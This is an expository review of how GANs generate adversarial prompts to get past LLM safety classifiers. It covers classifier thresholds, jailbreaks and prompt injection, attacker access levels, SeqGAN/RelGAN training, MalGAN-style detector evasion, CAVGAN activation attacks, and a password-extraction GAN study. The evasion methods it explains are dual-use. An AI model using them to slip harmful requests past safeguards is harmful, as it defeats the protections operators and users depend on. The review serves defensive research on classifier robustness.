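# GAN-generated adversarial prompts and the limits of static safety classifiers

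## What safety classifiers do and how attackers probe them

Companies that offer chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) often run other models alongside them, such as safety classifiers. A safety classifier labels text as harmful or harmless, and the surrounding software uses the label to decide whether the conversation continues. Someone who wants a forbidden answer must therefore get past both the classifier and the chatbot. Researchers have tried to generate prompts that do this automatically. One method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one model to produce examples and another to judge them.

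A chatbot can have two safety filters, one that checks the user's question before the chatbot starts work and one that checks the reply as it is written. A question about household chemicals might pass the first filter and still lead to a dangerous reply. If the second filter detects this, the software cuts the reply off and shows a stock refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind built at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots. At every token (a word or part of a word), its output filter estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, so the software can stop a reply mid-sentence. This protection works only if the software acts on the filter's estimates correctly. During testing, one attacker's report appeared to be a complete success, but the team traced it to a coding error that had let up to 128 more tokens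 through after the filter flagged the reply.

Real systems arrange their classifiers in different ways. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the input filter with one that judges the reply together with the prompt, because some replies look harmless without the prompt. In a later version, they used a classifier that needs little compute to screen all traffic and sent about a tenth of it to a second classifier that needs more. A flag therefore doesn't always block a request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) also lists logging, routing and escalating among an operator's options for a flagged request.

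### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to try to make a model produce something it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. In the standard example, an assistant opens an email for its user, and the email contains instructions from a stranger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user.

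The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection is not always clear. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Attacks with LSTM-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025), the GAN experiment most relevant here, took its training prompts from a game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret password. (LSTM, or long short-term memory, is an older and lighter kind of neural network than those behind current chatbots.) The attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak, but the password is not harmful content, and the player wants the chatbot to break a rule set by its operator.

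A classifier meant to catch jailbreaks looks for dangerous subject matter, but an injected instruction may contain none. An attacker's request to forward a document can have the same wording as a routine request from the account's owner.

### From a score to a block

Most classifiers produce a number before they produce a label. The network turns the text into a long list of numbers, *h*. A final layer multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and adds a constant, which gives *z = w·h + b*. A sigmoid function then squeezes *z* into the range between 0 and 1:

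*s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))*

A *z* of 0 gives a score *s* of 0.5, a *z* of 3 gives about 0.95 and a *z* of −3 gives about 0.05. The software blocks the text when *s* reaches a threshold the operator has chosen. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes classifiers with this kind of final layer, and Cunningham and colleagues use the same formula for small classifiers that take the chatbot's internal activity as input.

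Other classifiers are language models that write a verdict. *DARWIN* (2026) lists how several current ones reach it. For Google's ShieldGemma, the evaluator compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, which amounts to a threshold of one half between the two. Meta's Llama Guard 3 writes "safe" or "unsafe". That choice is also based on probabilities, but someone who sees only the word can't tell how close the decision was.

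Setting the threshold means choosing which mistakes to accept. *Beyond Red-Teaming* gives two methods, worked out on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. One picks the threshold with the best overall balance between catching harmful text and allowing harmless text. The other sets it at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the classifier misses none of them. That guarantee covers only the known examples, and a single harmful example with an unusually low score will lower the threshold so far that the classifier also flags a lot of harmless text.

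Companies tend to start by deciding how many refusals their customers will tolerate. Sharma and colleagues searched for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping wrongful refusals under fixed limits, such as at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on a public collection of multi-turn chats. Their first prototype, tuned for robustness without such limits, refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic.

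### Counting the mistakes

Lin, You and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect-Guard*, retrained Llama Guard 3 to write a short analysis of each prompt before its verdict, and tested it on WildGuardTest, a public set of 1,699 labelled prompts. Its results came out like this:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 651 | 103 | 754 |
| Harmless prompts | 142 | 803 | 945 |

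The detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that a classifier flags (651 of 754 harmful prompts, or 86.3%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags (142 of 945, or 15.0%). Neither rate means much without the other, because a filter that blocks everything detects every attack but also flags every harmless input.

The original Llama Guard 3 caught only 66.3% of the harmful prompts. The retrained version caught a good deal more, but it also blocked three or four times as many harmless prompts. The original raised 34 false alarms according to the paper's error analysis, or about 44 according to its table of results, and both come to less than 5%. Whether an operator should prefer the retrained version depends partly on how rare attacks are in real traffic. In this test, 44% of the prompts are harmful.

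A detection rate also depends on the standard used to decide what counts as harmful. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* (2026) describes a monitoring system that flags conversations for later review without blocking them. Anthropic reports that the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, so the figure excludes harmful conversations that both missed.

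Attack success rate is the least consistently defined of these measures. Broadly, it is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, but each study decides what the goal is. Lin and colleagues define it as one minus the detection rate. Their classifier missed 5 of 282 jailbreak prompts, so the attack success rate is 1.8%, although no chatbot answered any of the five. In *SoK*, a survey of such filters, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful only if it gets past the filter and the chatbot then produces harmful content. They report the share that gets past the filter separately. If 20 of 100 attacks pass a filter and the chatbot refuses 15 of those, the attack success rate is 20% by Lin and colleagues' definition and 5% by Wang and colleagues'.

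The papers also differ in how much harm counts as a successful attack. In most of their tests, Sharma and colleagues required an answer at least half as detailed as one from a model without safety training. In the GAN experiment, any leak about the password counted, even a clue or some of its letters. Comparing percentages from these papers without checking the definitions would be a mistake.

### Three things that go by the name of defence

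A classifier is a separate model. Its owner can retrain it, move its threshold or replace it without touching the chatbot.

A trained refusal is part of the chatbot itself. The developer trains the model on examples until it tends to decline certain requests, and no other program checks whether it does. A system-prompt instruction, which is text the operator places before the conversation, is weaker still. It might tell the model never to reveal a password, but only the model's tendency to follow instructions enforces it, and the attacker's text enters the same model right after it.

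Companies combine safety classifiers with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, describes trained refusals, safety classifiers and detection after the fact as layers of one approach. Layering makes sense for a company, but it makes test results hard to interpret, because a test of the whole system does not show which layer blocked an attack.

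Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer of their defences reduced successful attacks. They ran a sample of attack prompts from a programme in which they had paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, and about 14% against the same kind of model with trained refusals. Adding an input classifier cut the figure to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The trained refusals did almost nothing on these prompts. Few prompts succeeded even on the unprotected model, probably because the people who wrote them had been working against a system with classifiers and had often softened their questions to get through. The team also tested jailbreaks about chemical weapons, which they had screened to make sure they worked on a model without safety training. Of these, 86% succeeded against trained refusals alone and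 fewer than 5% once the classifiers were in place. The classifiers helped a lot in both tests, but the success rate against trained refusals alone differed between them largely because the team used different prompts.

The GAN experiment tested all three kinds of defence. The first target was Gandalf, a password game whose levels add progressively stronger protections, from simple instructions to keyword lists and outside models. The second was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, protected only by its training and an instruction to keep the password secret. The third was PromptGuard, a small Meta classifier that labels prompts as jailbreak, injection or benign. Only PromptGuard is purely a safety classifier. GPT-4o had no separate filter in this set-up, so a prompt that fooled it overcame only the instruction and the model's training.

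### What an attacker gets to see

How hard a classifier is to beat depends a great deal on what it gives away. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's full weights and can run it on their own machine. They can compute gradients, which show how a small change to any part of the input would move the score, and run as many trials as they like without anyone tracking them. This access helps less with text than with images, because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by tiny amounts. Nasr and colleagues still call gradient attacks on language models unreliable.

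An attacker who can see only the classifier's scores submits text and gets a number back. If two prompts are blocked with scores of 0.97 and 0.71, the attacker knows to keep working on the second, so even failed attempts guide the search.

An attacker who sees only the classifier's final verdict learns whether each prompt was blocked, but not how close it came to passing. With enough of these verdicts, the attacker can train a substitute model that approximates the hidden classifier and study that instead.

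Users of a hosted chatbot normally see only a reply or a refusal. Anyone can download PromptGuard or Llama Guard, so an attacker who knows that a company uses one of them starts with its full weights. Experiments often give attackers a level of access between these two. When Nasr and colleagues attacked stand-alone filters with a search program, they gave it both the confidence score and the flag. Sharma and colleagues gave their paid attackers no scores, but described the system's design and, for most of the programme, told each attacker which answers had counted before a second try. Both experiments deliberately gave attackers more information than they would ordinarily have. Nasr and colleagues also assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. They leave it to others to study the resources required.

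### Fixed defences and attackers who adapt

A static classifier is one whose weights and threshold do not change while attackers probe it. This is a matter of timing more than design. A company that retrains its filter every month has a static classifier between updates, and an attacker who needs a week has time to work. (Wang and colleagues use "static" for something else, a filter that leaves the user's text unaltered.)

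A static test set is a fixed list of known attack prompts that researchers use to score a defence. *GLiGuard* (2026) introduces a small, fast classifier and tests it on five existing collections of prompts and four of replies. Such lists take little effort to use and let different teams compare results, but their attacks predate the defence being tested, so nobody wrote them to target it. Worse, developers often train on similar attacks, in which case a good score may show only that the classifier has learned the old ones.

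An adaptive attacker revises its attack in response to the defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues show how much static and adaptive test results can differ, using two defences that rearrange or mark the text in the prompt. Attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time on a standard static test, but more than 95% of the time when a search program adjusted them to the defence.

An attack is adaptive when the attacker uses the filter's responses to choose the next prompt. This can be done by hand, as when a person rewords a request after every refusal. A program that generates a million variations on old attacks without checking how the filter responds is automated but not adaptive.

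The literature contains three views on attacks against safety classifiers. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Attacks* represents the view that small GANs are already a threat, because they run on modest hardware and let more people mass-produce attack prompts. The second view is that no fixed classifier withstands an attacker who adapts. The best evidence for it comes from Nasr and colleagues, who fully or largely broke all twelve defences they tried, including filters. Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust, but hold that classifiers are worth having if their makers keep attacking and rebuilding them. The three views differ on whether we can learn anything about adaptive attackers from experiments with GANs, whether retraining can keep pace with new attacks, and how much protection a filter gives if it stops most attempts but the attacker can keep trying.

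## How a GAN can be trained to write text or to evade a classifier

Whether a GAN adapts to a safety classifier depends on where its discriminator gets its labels. In the original design, which doesn't involve a safety classifier, the discriminator compares generated examples with real ones, and the generator learns to produce examples that look real. Generating text required additional techniques, because a generator that writes words cannot learn from its discriminator in the usual way. To train a GAN to evade a classifier, researchers also had to change what the discriminator learns to do.

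### The original game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and tested it on small images, including handwritten digits and faces. They compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *r* into an example, *G(r)*. The discriminator *D* takes an example *x* and estimates the probability that it came from the real data. A single formula sets the task for both:

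*min over G, max over D: V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(r)))]*

*E* is an average over real examples on the left and over generated ones on the right. Training adjusts *D* to raise *V* and *G* to lower it. Suppose the discriminator gives real examples a score of 0.9 and generated ones 0.2. Then *V* is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until its examples score 0.7, *V* falls to log 0.9 + log 0.3, or about −1.31.

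For any fixed generator we can work out the best possible discriminator. Take one particular example *x*, which turns up with probability *p_data* in the real data and *p_G* in the generator's output. It contributes *p_data · log D + p_G · log(1 − D)* to the total, and setting the derivative to zero gives

*D(x) = p_data / (p_data + p_G)*

If a sentence has probability 0.02 in the real data and 0.08 in the generator's output, the discriminator's best score for it is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2. In an equal mix of real and generated text, two out of ten copies of that sentence would be real. The low score pushes the generator to produce the sentence less often, until its probability falls to 0.02 and the score reaches 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the ideal game ends when the score is 0.5 everywhere. At that point the generator reproduces the real data distribution exactly and the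 discriminator can only guess.

The proof assumes that both models can represent any function and that the discriminator reaches its best state after every change to the generator. Neither assumption holds for real neural networks, and the survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they do not meet the usual conditions for guaranteed convergence. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this version of the game as interesting mostly because it is easy to analyse. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one training step for the discriminator with one for the generator.

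Goodfellow and colleagues also point out a problem at the start of training. An untrained generator produces obvious fakes, which the discriminator scores close to 0. If the discriminator ends in a sigmoid, log(1 − *D*) hardly changes with the sigmoid's input at such scores. A fake that scores 0.01 gives a slope of only 0.01, so the generator barely learns. They suggest training the generator to raise log *D* instead, which gives a slope of 0.99 for the same fake.

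### Why text is harder than images

With an image, the discriminator's gradient shows how making a pixel slightly darker or lighter would change the score, and the generator can make that change. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) explains that this approach makes little sense for text, because the vocabulary probably has no word that corresponds to such a slight change.

Training a GAN to write text is difficult because the generator has to choose individual words. It gives every word in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one word. Suppose it gives "letter" a probability of 0.40 and draws it. A tiny adjustment to the weights might raise that to 0.401, but with the same random draw the output would almost certainly still be "letter", and the discriminator's score would not change. Nie, Narodytska and Patel (2019) explain this mathematically in *RelGAN*.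 The draw acts as a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. The generator's gradient is a product that includes this slope, so it is zero too, however informative the discriminator is.

### SeqGAN: reward instead of gradient

Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, to get around this problem. In their system, SeqGAN, the generator picks each word based on the text so far. The discriminator's score for the finished sentence is the reward. The reward only sets how strongly training reinforces the word choices that led to it, so no gradient has to pass through the words.

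This leaves a question of credit. The discriminator scores only complete sentences, whereas training needs a value for every word. SeqGAN fills the gap with rollouts. Say the generator has written four words of a twenty-word sentence and picked a fifth. The generator now finishes the sentence several times at random, the discriminator scores every version, and the average becomes the value of the fifth word:

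*Q = (1/N) · (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N)*

If four completions score 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the word's score is their average, 0.35. The last word of a sentence needs no rollouts, since the discriminator can score the finished sentence directly. Rollouts take a lot of computing, because a twenty-word sentence with ten rollouts per word requires 190 extra completions.

The update uses a policy gradient. For each chosen word, the method finds the change in weights that would make that choice more likely, multiplies it by *Q* and adds the results together. Every *Q* is positive, so every chosen word gets some push towards a higher probability. But other things being equal, a word with a *Q* of 0.35 gets a push 3.5 times as strong as a word with a *Q* of 0.10. Probabilities must add up to 1, so over many updates the word with the lower *Q* becomes less likely.

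Yu and colleagues first taught the generator to predict the next word in real text, the ordinary way to train a language model, and gave the discriminator some initial training on the generator's output. They then alternated between training the two, using equal numbers of real and freshly generated sentences to retrain the discriminator.

The SeqGAN paper tested its method on sequences produced by a randomly initialised network, which made it possible to calculate exactly how improbable each generated sequence was under the true source. On this measure, where lower is better, random output scored 10.31, ordinary next-word training 9.04 and SeqGAN 8.74. Nie and colleagues later reported a score of 5.75 for the source's own sequences, so adversarial training closed only about a tenth of the gap left by ordinary training. SeqGAN did better on short Chinese poems. Seventy experts judged 20 poems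 of each kind and thought SeqGAN's were human work 54% of the time, compared with 42% for ordinary training and 60% for real poems.

Yu and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the training schedule. When they updated the generator many times for each discriminator update, the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. Learning was stable when they retrained the discriminator before the generator got far ahead.

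### RelGAN: a blend instead of a word

RelGAN uses the Gumbel-softmax relaxation instead of rewards and rollouts. The relaxation approximates the discrete choice of a word with a smooth function, so gradients can pass through it.

RelGAN first rearranges the random draw by adding a separate random number to each word's score and taking the word with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, which gives each word exactly the same chance of being picked as in an ordinary draw. (Each number is −log(−log *U*), where *U* is picked at random between 0 and 1.) These numbers don't depend on the generator's weights, so only the step that picks the highest total still blocks the gradient.

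RelGAN replaces that step with a softmax, which gives every word a share:

*share of word i = e^(β · total_i) / (sum of e^(β · total_j) over all words j)*

If three words have totals of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 67%, 24% and 9% when *β* is 1. When *β* is 5, the first word's share is 99.3%. During training, the discriminator receives a blend of the words in these proportions instead of a single word. A small change to any word's score then slightly changes the blend and the discriminator's score, which gives the generator a gradient to follow.

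A high *β* makes the blend nearly identical to a real word, but it also makes the gradients erratic, because their variance grows with the square of *β*. Nie and colleagues therefore start with a low *β*, which gives steadier gradients but blends that are further from anything a person would write, and raise it during training. On a collection of image captions, a final *β* of 100 produced sentences that overlapped more with real captions than a final *β* of 1,000 did, but the sentences were less varied.

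RelGAN scored 6.68 on the artificial sequences, far better than SeqGAN's 8.74 (lower is better). Besides adding the relaxation, Nie and colleagues replaced SeqGAN's LSTM generator with a network that has several memory slots, and gave the discriminator several numerical versions of each sentence to compare. Their tests indicated that all three changes contributed to the improvement. RelGAN still needs next-word training before adversarial training.

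### Mode collapse

A GAN can fail through mode collapse, which Goodfellow and colleagues nicknamed "the Helvetica scenario". The generator turns many different random inputs into the same few outputs, which lack most of the variety in the real data.

The formula for the best discriminator shows how this can happen. Suppose the real data consists of two kinds of sentence in equal numbers, and the generator writes only one kind. The best discriminator gives that kind a score of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third, and gives the missing kind a score of 1. The generator would score higher by switching, but it gets feedback only on sentences it has produced, so it gets none on the missing kind. If it happens to write a sentence of that kind, and the discriminator stays fixed for a while, the easiest way to raise its score is to write nothing else, and it collapses onto that kind instead. Goodfellow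 and colleagues therefore warn against training the generator too far without updating the discriminator.

Nie and colleagues suggest two possible causes of low variety in text GANs: a generator too weak to cover all the kinds of text in the data, or a discriminator whose feedback is too crude to steer the generator away from repetitive output. Their results show that adversarial training can reduce variety. One of their measures is how improbable real captions are under the trained model, and a high score means the model no longer covers part of the data. Ordinary next-word training scored 0.72, SeqGAN scored 1.08, and RelGAN scored 0.66 at the setting that favoured variety.

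A fully collapsed generator is little more useful to an attacker than a single prompt. It also makes success rates hard to interpret. If 1,000 outputs are near copies of one prompt that passes a filter, the attack success rate is close to 100%, but the filter's owner has only one attack to fix.

### Imitating old attacks or evading a classifier

Given a collection of attack prompts, SeqGAN and RelGAN learn to write similar ones. The discriminator compares the generator's output with existing attacks, and a high score means the prompt resembles them. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Attacks with LSTM-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* used both systems this way on the prompts from the password game.

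In evasion training, the discriminator's labels come from the classifier under attack rather than from whether an example is real or generated. The discriminator learns to reproduce those labels, so its score estimates whether the classifier would flag an example. The generator then learns to produce examples that the classifier is unlikely to flag.

A GAN that perfectly imitated a collection of attacks would produce each attack exactly as often as it appears in the collection, so a classifier that flags 90% of the collection would also flag 90% of the GAN's output. Actual GANs imitate imperfectly, so their detection rate may be higher or lower, but imitation training does not aim to lower it. Evasion training does, and it needs the classifier's outputs throughout training, which imitation training does not require.

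Malware researchers have trained GANs both to evade detectors and to imitate real malware data so that defenders can enlarge a small training set. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) reviews both uses. The standard example of evasion training is a malware system from 2017.

### MalGAN

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) assumes an attacker who can submit programs to a malware detector and learn only whether it flags them. The attacker doesn't know what kind of model the detector uses or what its weights are. The paper's system, MalGAN, describes each program by 160 binary features, each recording whether the program uses a particular operating system function.

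The generator takes the features of a malicious program, *m*, and some random numbers, *r*, and outputs features to add. It never removes features, because removing one, such as the function for writing files, could break the program. The result is again a list of zeros and ones, so a gradient can't pass through it, which is the same problem a text GAN has. Hu and Tan's solution resembles the one RelGAN later used for words. The hidden detector receives the rounded list, but when the generator trains, MalGAN's own discriminator receives the unrounded numbers, which a gradient can pass through.

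That discriminator is a substitute model, fitted to the hidden detector's verdicts. In MalGAN *D(x)* is the estimated probability that a program is malicious, so a high score is bad for the attacker. The substitute's loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

*L_D = −E_passed[log(1 − D(x))] − E_flagged[log D(x)]*

The loss takes one average over the programs that the hidden detector passed and another over those it flagged, regardless of whether they are actually malware. If the detector passes a piece of malware and the substitute gives it a score of 0.9, its term in the average for passed programs is −log 0.1, or 2.30. With a score of 0.1, the term would be only 0.11. The substitute therefore learns to copy the detector's mistakes as well as its correct decisions.

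The generator's loss is

*L_G = E_malware[log D(G(m, r))]*

which training also makes as small as possible. A modified program with a substitute score of 0.9 contributes −0.11, and one with a score of 0.1 contributes −2.30. In each round, MalGAN modifies a batch of malware, collects the hidden detector's verdicts on it and on a batch of harmless programs, updates the substitute and then updates the generator. The two networks are hardly adversaries any more. Hu and Tan describe them as working together against the detector, which stays outside the GAN and does not change.

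Hu and Tan tested the attack on six detectors, using about 180,000 programs from a program-sharing website, some 30% of them malware. One detector was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and its detection rate on test data fell from 95.38% to 0.19%. The attacker and the detector had learned from the same programs, which helps the attacker, so Hu and Tan repeated the test with separate training data for each. The random forest's rate still fell from 94.95% to 0.80%. The highest detection rate after the attack in the repeat was 2.11%, for a single decision tree. Since attackers and antivirus companies both draw on public sources, Hu and Tan expect real conditions to lie between the two tests.

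Hu and Tan also tried an older attack that changes one feature at a time, guided by the gradient of a substitute model. With a substitute trained only on unmodified programs, the random forest still caught 90.96% of the altered malware in the test set. The substitute had never learned how the forest classifies altered programs. Retraining it on altered programs lowered the detection rate to 46.18% on the training data, but only to 90.12% on the test data. Retraining the substitute therefore doesn't alone explain MalGAN's success. Hu and Tan credit the generator, which learns a general way of altering programs and can apply it to new ones.

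The MalGAN experiment favors the attacker, mainly by revealing which 160 features the detector uses. Hu and Tan argue that a patient attacker could find this out by altering programs and noting when the verdict changes, but in the experiment MalGAN starts with the list. The attacker also gets unlimited verdicts. By the paper's figures, MalGAN trained on roughly 32,000 malicious programs and needed about 40 passes through them before the random forest's detection rate neared zero, which suggests roughly 1.3 million verdicts on modified malware. An attacker with the antivirus program on their own computer can collect these in private, but the same number of attempts on a hosted chatbot would be harder to hide.

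Hu and Tan also measured detection on altered lists of features, and reported no test of working programs built from them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) distinguishes an attack on a feature list from an attack with a real program that has those features. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) explains that getting from a feature list to a program is hard because there is no general way to work backwards from features, and because changing a program can break it or alter other features. Prompts are easier in one respect, since any string of words is a prompt and nothing has to run. But a reworded prompt can lose its meaning, in which case a classifier may be right to pass it and the attacker gains nothing.

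### Later malware GANs

*Mal-D2GAN* (Hoang, Pham and Bui, 2025) adds a second discriminator to MalGAN's design. One discriminator learns to copy the hidden detector's verdicts, as in MalGAN, and the other learns to tell generated malware from harmless programs using the true labels. The generator has to get low scores from both, so it learns to evade the detector and imitate harmless software at the same time. *Mal-D2GAN* also replaces the logarithms in the losses with squared errors.

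They tested Mal-D2GAN on 20,000 programs and reran MalGAN for comparison. The table gives detection rates on altered test malware for four kinds of detector that Hu and Tan had also used:

| Detector | MalGAN, as reported by Hu and Tan | MalGAN, rerun by Hoang and colleagues | Mal-D2GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.19% | 31.80% | 2.38% |
| Decision tree | 0.16% | 6.33% | 0.10% |
| Support vector machine | 0.00% | 5.20% | 0.00% |
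| Neural network | 0.00% | 37.15% | 0.18% |

Mal-D2GAN got almost all of its altered malware past these detectors, but MalGAN did much worse in the rerun than in 2017. Two kinds of detector that Hu and Tan had not tried, gradient boosting and nearest neighbours, still caught more than half of MalGAN's altered malware. Shorter training may be part of the reason. Hoang and colleagues report 20 passes through a much smaller collection, whereas Hu and Tan's detection rate levelled off only after about 40. The programs and features also differed. These differences make it hard to tell how much Mal-D2GAN's second discriminator helped, but MalGAN's near-zero detection rates clearly depend on the set-up.

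Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense*, applied the same approach to Android apps. Their detector represents an app as a graph, with links between functions that occur together in the code, and their generator adds functions and links while keeping the originals. The attack also lowered detection, and retraining the detector on the generated graphs restored it. Retraining had restored detection for Hu and Tan too, until they retrained MalGAN in response.

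Rullo proposes a competing method and is more sceptical of evasion training, at least as a source of training data for defenders. The generated examples tend to cluster just across the detector's boundary, and the method can't guarantee a varied set, or even one success. MalGAN's loss, for example, rewards a program for passing the detector but doesn't reward variety. The lack of variety matters less to an attacker, who may need only one working example, than to a defender who needs broad coverage.

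### A GAN inside the language model

*CAVGAN* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) applies adversarial training to a language model's internal representations, without generating text. Each layer of the model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, and a simple classifier can usually separate the lists for harmful requests from those for harmless ones. CAVGAN's discriminator learns this separation from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The generator learns to shift a harmful request's numbers to the harmless side, and the discriminator learns in turn to recognise the shifted versions.

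Working with numbers avoids the problem of choosing words, but the attacker needs the model's weights to alter its internal activity while it runs. The result also can't be typed into a hosted chatbot as a prompt. With access to the weights, the attack made three open models comply with most of the harmful requests in the tests.

Li and colleagues then used the discriminator as a defence. It scores the model's internal representation of each incoming prompt. If the score crosses a threshold, the software puts a safety warning in front of the prompt and the model answers again. The results were as follows:

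| Model | Attacks resisted, without and with the defence | Harmless requests answered, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.12% → 91.12% | 98.00% → 91.40% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 11.34% → 77.22% | 99.60% → 93.60% |
| Mistral-8B | 18.59% → 76.37% | 99.60% → 91.06% |

The paper's abstract gives an average defence rate of 84.17%, which matches the average for the first two models only. With Mistral included, the average is 81.6%. CAVGAN resisted more attacks on all three models than the two existing defences Li and colleagues tested. But it also reduced the share of harmless prompts answered by 6 to 9 percentage points, which is a lot for a public chatbot. Anthropic's engineers allowed half a percentage point of extra refusals on a different set of chats.

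The test set was static because its attacks came from an existing collection of jailbreak templates. The discriminator is also static once training ends, and an attacker who has its weights could train a new generator against it. Li and colleagues do not report testing the discriminator against such an attack.

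## The view that cheap generators already threaten fixed defences

An attacker needs the target model's weights to use a GAN as Li and colleagues did. People who see cheap generators as a present threat have in mind an attacker with an ordinary computer, a public list of old attacks and no inside knowledge of the target. This attacker trains a small GAN to imitate the list and sends its output in bulk. Sharaf Rashid and six colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Attacks with LSTM-Based Generative Adversarial Networks*. They work at MIT, two other universities and the research institute of the Brazilian bank Itaú.

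### The case for taking small GANs seriously

Rashid and colleagues think many attackers cannot afford the powerful graphics processors needed for the obvious way to mass-produce attack prompts, which is to train an openly available large language model further on a collection of them. An LSTM-based GAN is far smaller. In the settings they list for SeqGAN, the generator keeps track of the sentence so far with 32 numbers, and its recurrent part has about 8,000 weights, not counting the tables that turn words into numbers and back.

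Small GANs produce worse text than language models, but Rashid and colleagues think this matters less for attacks than for most writing, because a prompt meant to confuse a chatbot doesn't have to read well.

They also expect GANs to write different attacks from those that language models write. An LSTM-based GAN and a transformer (the kind of network behind current chatbots) learn in different ways, so they should pick up different patterns from the same examples. A filter trained on attacks by people and language models might then miss a GAN's attacks, and an attacker could use both kinds of generator to produce a wider range of attacks.

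A generator can make up for a low success rate by producing many prompts. If its prompts work 9% of the time, it succeeds about once in every 11 tries. Gandalf, the password game in the experiment, lets players send as many messages as they like, according to Lakera's *Who is Gandalf*.

The argument from cost is weaker than it looks. Rashid and colleagues trained all their models on an MIT supercomputing cluster, using a graphics processor with 32 GB of memory. They write that much less powerful hardware would be enough, but give no training times or memory use. Their comparison model, a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, is also cheap. They stored its weights in 4 bits each, so the model takes up roughly half a gigabyte, and they trained only a small set of added weights. Someone with a gaming computer could probably do the same. The case for worrying about GANs in particular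 therefore depends mostly on whether their attacks get past defences that stop other attacks.

### Training on a password game

The training data came from the 278,945 messages that players sent to Mosscap, a variant of Gandalf that Lakera made for a public hacking event in 2023. Rashid and colleagues chose this collection because success is easy to measure. In more varied collections, the attacks target chatbots with different instructions, so what counts as success varies between prompts.

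They removed messages shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 150, and messages very close in meaning to others. This left 52,316 messages for training and 15,732 for testing, together about a quarter of the original collection. The split is 77-23, though they describe it as 70-30. The similarity filter was lenient, because a stricter one would have left fewer than 40,000 messages. Many of the remaining messages start the same way and differ only at the end, so some test messages probably have near copies in the training set.

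Nothing in this cleaning selected for prompts that had worked. The GANs learned to imitate what players typed, including their failures.

SeqGAN got 120 passes of ordinary next-word training and 200 of adversarial training. RelGAN got 150 ordinary passes, then 3,000 adversarial ones according to the paper's text or 2,000 according to its settings table. Each model then generated 5,000 prompts. The table also lists a maximum length of 20 tokens for SeqGAN and 150 for RelGAN. If those settings applied, SeqGAN could not match the length of many of the human prompts, and its weaker results may be due as much to length as to the training method.

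The experiment doesn't compare the GANs with an LSTM trained only on next-word prediction. A copy of either GAN saved just before its adversarial training would have shown what that training added. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the results are evidence about GANs in particular or only about small text generators.

The data also cover a narrow range of attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which compares classifiers on 18 collections of prompts, merges its Gandalf data into Mosscap for most of its tests because the two games use identical system prompts. So in the Gandalf test, the GANs were attacking almost the same game their training prompts came from. Rashid and colleagues suggest that their findings extend, with minimal adjustments, to attacks that produce offensive content or spam, but they report no test of this. There is some reason to doubt it, because a garbled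 message may be enough to make a chatbot reveal a hint about a password, but a request for detailed harmful instructions has to stay clear enough for the chatbot to follow.

### What the generators wrote

Rashid and colleagues used BLEU and BERTScore to measure how closely the generated prompts resembled human ones and each other. BLEU counts shared sequences of up to four words. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so similar meanings also raise the score.

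| | SeqGAN | RelGAN | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest match to human prompts, BLEU | 82.23% | 90.40% | 87.83% |
| Closest match to human prompts, BERTScore | 38.26% | 61.66% | 47.40% |
| Similarity to the model's own other prompts, BLEU | 92.41% | 97.69% | 95.69% |
| Similarity to the model's own other prompts, BERTScore | 1.23% | 25.33% | 4.82% |
| Unique words as a share of all words | 79.31% | 83.36% | 79.95% |

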